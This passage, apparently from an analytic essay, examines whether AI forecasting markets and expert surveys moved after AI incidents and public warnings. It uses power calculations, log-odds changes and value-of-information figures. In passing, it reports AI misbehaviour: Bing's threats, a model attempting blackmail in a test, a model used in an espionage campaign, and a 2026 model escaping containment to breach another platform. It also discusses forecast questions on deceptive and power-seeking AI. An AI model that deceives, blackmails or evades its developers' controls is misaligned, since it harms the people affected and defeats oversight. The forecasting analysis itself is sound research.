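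The four readings of AI's share of the blame give a rough idea of the noise that a release effect would have to overcome. Squaring the three changes in log-odds, adding them up and dividing by the 20 months they span gives a variance of 0.028 a month. If the forecast wanders at random, its standard deviation over six weeks is

√(0.028 × 1.4) ≈ 0.2

The expected response of 0.09 is less than half of that. To detect an effect 80% of the time at the usual 0.05 threshold, its average has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, so the number of releases needed is

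(2.8 × 0.2 / 0.09)² ≈ 40

If each release moved the forecast by ten percentage points, a study would need 40 releases whose windows don't overlap. At six weeks each, those windows would take more than four and a half years. If each release moved the forecast by 4 points, the study would need about 250 releases.

Four readings are too few to estimate noise well, and some of the movement between them may be a response to releases. If a full history showed less noise, a study would need fewer releases. Even with half as much noise, though, it would need about ten well-separated releases that each moved the forecast by ten percentage points, or more than 60 ordinary ones.

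## What the forecasts did around incidents and public warnings

Few forecasting questions are about harm from AI, which makes reactions to incidents harder to trace than reactions to model releases. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, collected 265 AI questions with deadlines in 2027 or later, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold. They classed 191 as being about AI's abilities or investment in it, and only 27 as being about harms. (A question could belong to more than one class.)

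### The nearest readings

These are the closest readings quoted so far from before and after each event. The sites' own histories would give much closer ones.

| Event | Reading before | Reading after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's threats, February 2023 | Ragnarök, June 2022 | Ragnarök, September 2023 | Roughly doubled |
| Pause letter and extinction statement, spring 2023 | The same | The same | The same |
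| Two Grok episodes and the Claude blackmail finding, May to July 2025 | Manifold's $1 billion market, April 2025 | Mid-July 2025 | None |
| Claude espionage disclosure, November 2025 | AI's share of the blame, October 2025 | June 2026 | 27% to 25% |

The two Ragnarök readings are too far apart in time to isolate a reaction to the chatbot. None of the questions about accidents or cyberattacks discussed so far has a known reading from before February 2023 that could replace them.

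The espionage readings are about eight months apart and measure AI's share of the total risk, so they are hardly better.

The readings from the summer of 2025 are more useful. All six prices on Manifold's $1 billion market were the same in mid-July as in April, despite the three incidents in between. The prices are unlikely to have moved and then all returned to where they started, so there was probably very little trading, which makes the unchanged prices weak evidence that the incidents had no effect. Still, the nearest deadline was only months away, so anyone who thought the incidents made a costly accident in 2025 more likely could have bet on it and expected to collect.

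An alarming incident can be weak evidence about the event a question describes, so traders had good reasons not to bet. Embarrassing posts by a chatbot cause little damage of the kind that counts toward the market's resolution, and a blackmail attempt inside a test does not cause $1 billion in damage.

### The malfunction questions

Among questions about accidents, the largest recorded rise was on Metaculus's question of whether an AI malfunction will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032. The forecast was 25% when Samotsvety quoted it in October 2024 and was still 25% in early 2025. By October 2025 it had risen to 40%, with 41 forecasters, according to dschwarz and will_aldred's question page. The version with a lower threshold, 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, was at 80% in both early and late 2025.

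The rise is slightly larger after adjusting for the passage of time. At a constant yearly risk, the 25% forecast should have fallen to about 23% over those eight months, so the abnormal movement is about 0.8 in log-odds, twice the smallest shift of interest in the plan for a preregistered study. The 80% forecast should have fallen to about 76% but stayed level, an abnormal rise of about 0.2 in log-odds.

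Incidents are a possible explanation, since the May and July Grok episodes and the blackmail finding all fell between the two readings. But an incident should move the lower threshold at least as much as the higher one. If the same evidence had doubled the odds on both questions, the 80% would have become 89%. Any malfunction that passes the higher threshold also passes the lower one, so dividing the two forecasts gives the implied chance that a disaster of the smaller size is followed or accompanied by one of the larger size before 2032:

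0.25 / 0.80 = 31% in early 2025

0.40 / 0.80 = 50% in October 2025

Forecasters would need to have concluded that accidents will be much bigger but hardly more likely. A chatbot praising Hitler is not evidence for that. They might conclude it if they generally expected AI to be running more important systems by 2031, but then they would be reacting to AI's progress and not to an incident.

Forecasts on other catastrophe questions don't fit a general rise in alarm either. The forecast on the 1,000-death question stayed at 25% in the winter of 2024–2025, when the forecast on will_aldred's question about extinction after AGI rose from 1% to 7%. The 1,000-death forecast then rose while the extinction forecast was falling back to 2%.

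Noise could produce a rise of this size. With Metaculus' weights, 41 forecasts have about the precision of 20 equally weighted ones. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, as in the earlier calculations, the standard error of the median is about

1.25 × 1.5 / √20 = 0.42

If the October crowd were a new random sample from the same population, the difference between the two readings would have a standard error of √2 × 0.42, or about 0.6. A change of 0.8 or more in either direction would happen by chance about one time in six. Overlap between the real crowds reduces this noise, but the earlier crowd may have been smaller, which would increase it.

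A neighboring question, on whether a cyberattack on AI systems will cause a major US blackout before 2028, shows how little it can take to move a forecast. One Metaculus page displayed the question at 9% with 44 forecasters, and the page for dschwarz and will_aldred's question displayed it at 11% with 45. That is a difference of 0.2 in log-odds with one more forecaster, although some of the other 44 may also have updated.

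A change in who was forecasting is just as plausible. If 35% of the weight on the 1,000-death question was already on forecasts above 40%, three newcomers who also forecast above 40% would lift the median past 40%. The question was open by October 2024, so forecasts from that autumn or earlier may have expired during 2025, and the median would also have risen if those that expired without being renewed were mostly low.

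Knowing how many people were forecasting in early 2025 would help separate these explanations. Without that number, noise or a change in who was forecasting explains the pattern better than the incidents do, mainly because the busier question with the lower threshold barely moved.

### Two questions that expired too early

Neither of the two short-dated questions that resolved No was open during any of the five listed incidents, so they can't show how forecasters reacted. They otherwise seem well suited to showing a reaction, because they were about specific harms and forecasters could expect to see the answer. The question about a major cyberattack using LLMs opened in September 2023, seven months after the Bing episode, and closed at the end of 2024, before the first Grok episode. In November 2025, almost 11 months after it closed, Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, which might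 have led to a Yes resolution.

The question about an AI cyberattack on infrastructure was open for one of the two public warnings, the extinction statement. It opened on 23 May 2023, a week before the statement, which is too late to give a usable baseline.

Forecasters had already nearly ruled out a Yes, so the No results at the end of 2024 gave them almost no reason to revise other forecasts.

### Why an incident can lower a forecast

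Even with complete data, it isn't obvious which way a catastrophe forecast should move after an incident. One can split the risk into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(AI becomes dangerous) × P(the response fails)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that dangerous AI will be built and a 50% chance that it will cause a catastrophe if it is. Her forecast of catastrophe is then 20%. A bad accident persuades her that dangerous AI is more likely, so she raises the first estimate to 50%. The accident also frightens governments into acting, so she lowers the second to 40%. Her forecast is still 20%, and an event study would record no reaction even though she changed both estimates.

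For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Eleven were "concerned" experts, with a median forecast of 25%. The other eleven were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters, with a median of 0.1%. They read, debated and forecast for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after the release of GPT-4 and the publication of the pause letter.

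Six members of the concerned group lowered their forecasts, none raised them, and the median fell to 20%. This is the opposite of what we would expect if warnings simply raised forecasts. Three of the six cited the response to AI risk. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted so far, and mentioned "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the extinction statement, which came out the day before the project ended. Another went from 25% to 20% because people were taking the risk more seriously than expected. The third went from 21% to 18% after thinking more about regulation, which now seemed likely in the US and the EU.

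The fall from 60% to 30% is −1.25 in log-odds, larger than any change on the malfunction questions, and it went in the opposite direction from the one that the incident hypothesis predicts. It is one person's forecast, though, and the participants were also spending dozens of hours on the arguments. The skeptics went both ways. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and the median ended at 0.12%. (A sixth skeptic's forecast rose only because the original number was a typo.)

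Rosenberg and colleagues also asked both groups what they would forecast if particular events happened by 2030. The answers about "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events in which AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people, are the clearest sign of how uncertain the direction is:

| Median forecast of existential catastrophe | If the warning shots happen | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
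| Concerned, about ten minutes' thought | 37% | 23% |
| Concerned, about an hour's thought | 17% | 23% |
| Skeptics, about ten minutes' thought | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Skeptics, about an hour's thought | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The concerned group thought the deaths would be bad news in the quick round and good news in the longer one. With only eleven people, some of this may be noise. But the two groups could sensibly differ. The skeptics doubted theoretical arguments and wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, so they would learn something about AI from a deadly accident. The concerned group already believed in the danger, so much of what it would learn is how society responds.

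Metaculus probably has both forecasters with low estimates and forecasters with high ones, so an incident could raise the low forecasts and lower the high ones without moving the median. A researcher with individual forecasts could check for this by separately tracking people who were below and above the median before the event.

Less dramatic events made little difference to the forecasts. For a question about cyberattacks, the concerned group's median forecast was 21% whether or not the attacks happened, and the skeptics' median differed by only 0.02 points between the two cases.

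A public warning signed by AI researchers and company heads may change few minds about the danger, because skeptics discount the signatories and the concerned already agree with them. People give more weight to the opinions of those who already think as they do. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether leading alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, would become less worried. A change of mind among those researchers would not have moved the median skeptic at all.

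### What forecasters said would move them

McCaslin and colleagues searched more systematically for informative events. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skeptical superforecasters, all of whom had taken part in the 2023 collaboration, spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose a shorter list, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in it. Eleven concerned experts each answered a random part of that list, so only four to six experts answered each question.

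The study ranks questions by how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. If U is extinction by 2100 and c is the event, the *value of information* is

P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

where KL measures how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

One superforecaster, for instance, put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same person saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would lock large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or other parts of normal life, and would raise the extinction forecast to 10% if that happened. The formula gives the lockout question a value of 0.0020 for this forecaster. That is 25% of the maximum, 0.0079, which is the value of knowing for certain whether extinction will happen.

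The table gives the average probability of each of four incidents and the average factor by which it would multiply the forecast of extinction. The starting forecasts averaged 0.25% for superforecasters and 17% for experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | On the incident list by the end of 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI locks many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 16%, ×13 | 37%, ×1.9 | Nothing close |
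| A top laboratory's AI behaves deceptively by 2030 | 32%, ×3.2 | 66%, ×1.1 | Arguably |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38%, ×2.4 | 54%, ×1.4 | Only in part |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6%, ×23 | – | Nothing close |

The two largest multipliers each depend heavily on a single forecaster. For the lockout, the superforecaster in the example would multiply their extinction forecast by 100, while the other seven would hardly change theirs on average.

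The question about deception can resolve Yes in several ways, including if a top laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively or did something equivalent. Anthropic's blackmail finding comes close, although blackmail isn't quite the same as deception. The blackmail also resembles the power-seeking in the third question, which includes attempts to manipulate people. But that question requires the developer to try to disable or destroy the system, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on the day it published the finding. The espionage campaign doesn't satisfy the third question either, because human hackers were directing the model.

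So at most one of the four events had happened by the end of 2025, and it was the one experts most expected. That limits how much it could raise their forecasts. Since P(U) is at least P(c) × P(U|c), an event c can multiply the forecast of an outcome U by at most 1/P(c). For an event with a 66% chance, the limit is 1.5, and the experts' average answer was 1.1.

Typical answers are a better guide to a median forecast than average ones. Across the study's questions with 2030 deadlines, the middle half of superforecasters' multipliers ran from 1 to 1.5, and the middle half of experts' from 1 to 1.2. lbiii's Metaculus question asks about the same outcome as the study, a population below 5,000 because of AI, and its forecast was 2%. Applying multipliers of 1 to 1.5, a typical participant starting from 2% would move to between 2% and 3% after one of the study's events had fully happened. Most incidents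 of 2023–2025 fell well short of those events, so little or no movement is consistent with these answers, at least for people like the study's participants.

However, people may be poor judges of how they would react. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of seven superforecasters in the study roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. None of the five listed incidents happened in those months. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that other events, or the exercise of thinking through scenarios, may have caused the increases.

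### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its containment and breached Hugging Face, an AI platform. This incident is much closer to the events in the study than anything in 2023–2025, since the study's examples of power-seeking include hacking and evading the developer's controls. If OpenAI tried to disable the model in response, the power-seeking question could resolve Yes. The participants' multipliers would then raise a 2% forecast to 2.8% for experts or 4.8% for superforecasters.

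Two earlier sets of forecasts are good baselines for July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about major AI harms between 19 May and 10 June, and Metaculus has a June forecast of AI's share of the blame. Asking the same people the survey question again would avoid most of the problems with newcomers and stale forecasts. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a different survey, released the week after the news, in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the experts presumably answered before the breach, and there is no earlier round to compare their answers with.

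Some of the most relevant markets have too few traders to be useful. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, about harm within any three-day period by 2027, had three traders. Its expected toll was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, almost entirely because of a 5% chance on the highest category. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave a 45% chance of near-extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they did not, but only two people had traded on it.

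A better market to look at is one in McCaslin and colleagues' collection on whether an AI will escape containment by 2029. It resolves Yes if an AI ends up running on a second server without anyone deliberately copying it there or intending it to run there. Breaking into another company's platform doesn't necessarily meet that condition, so the price could have moved a long way in July without jumping to 100%.
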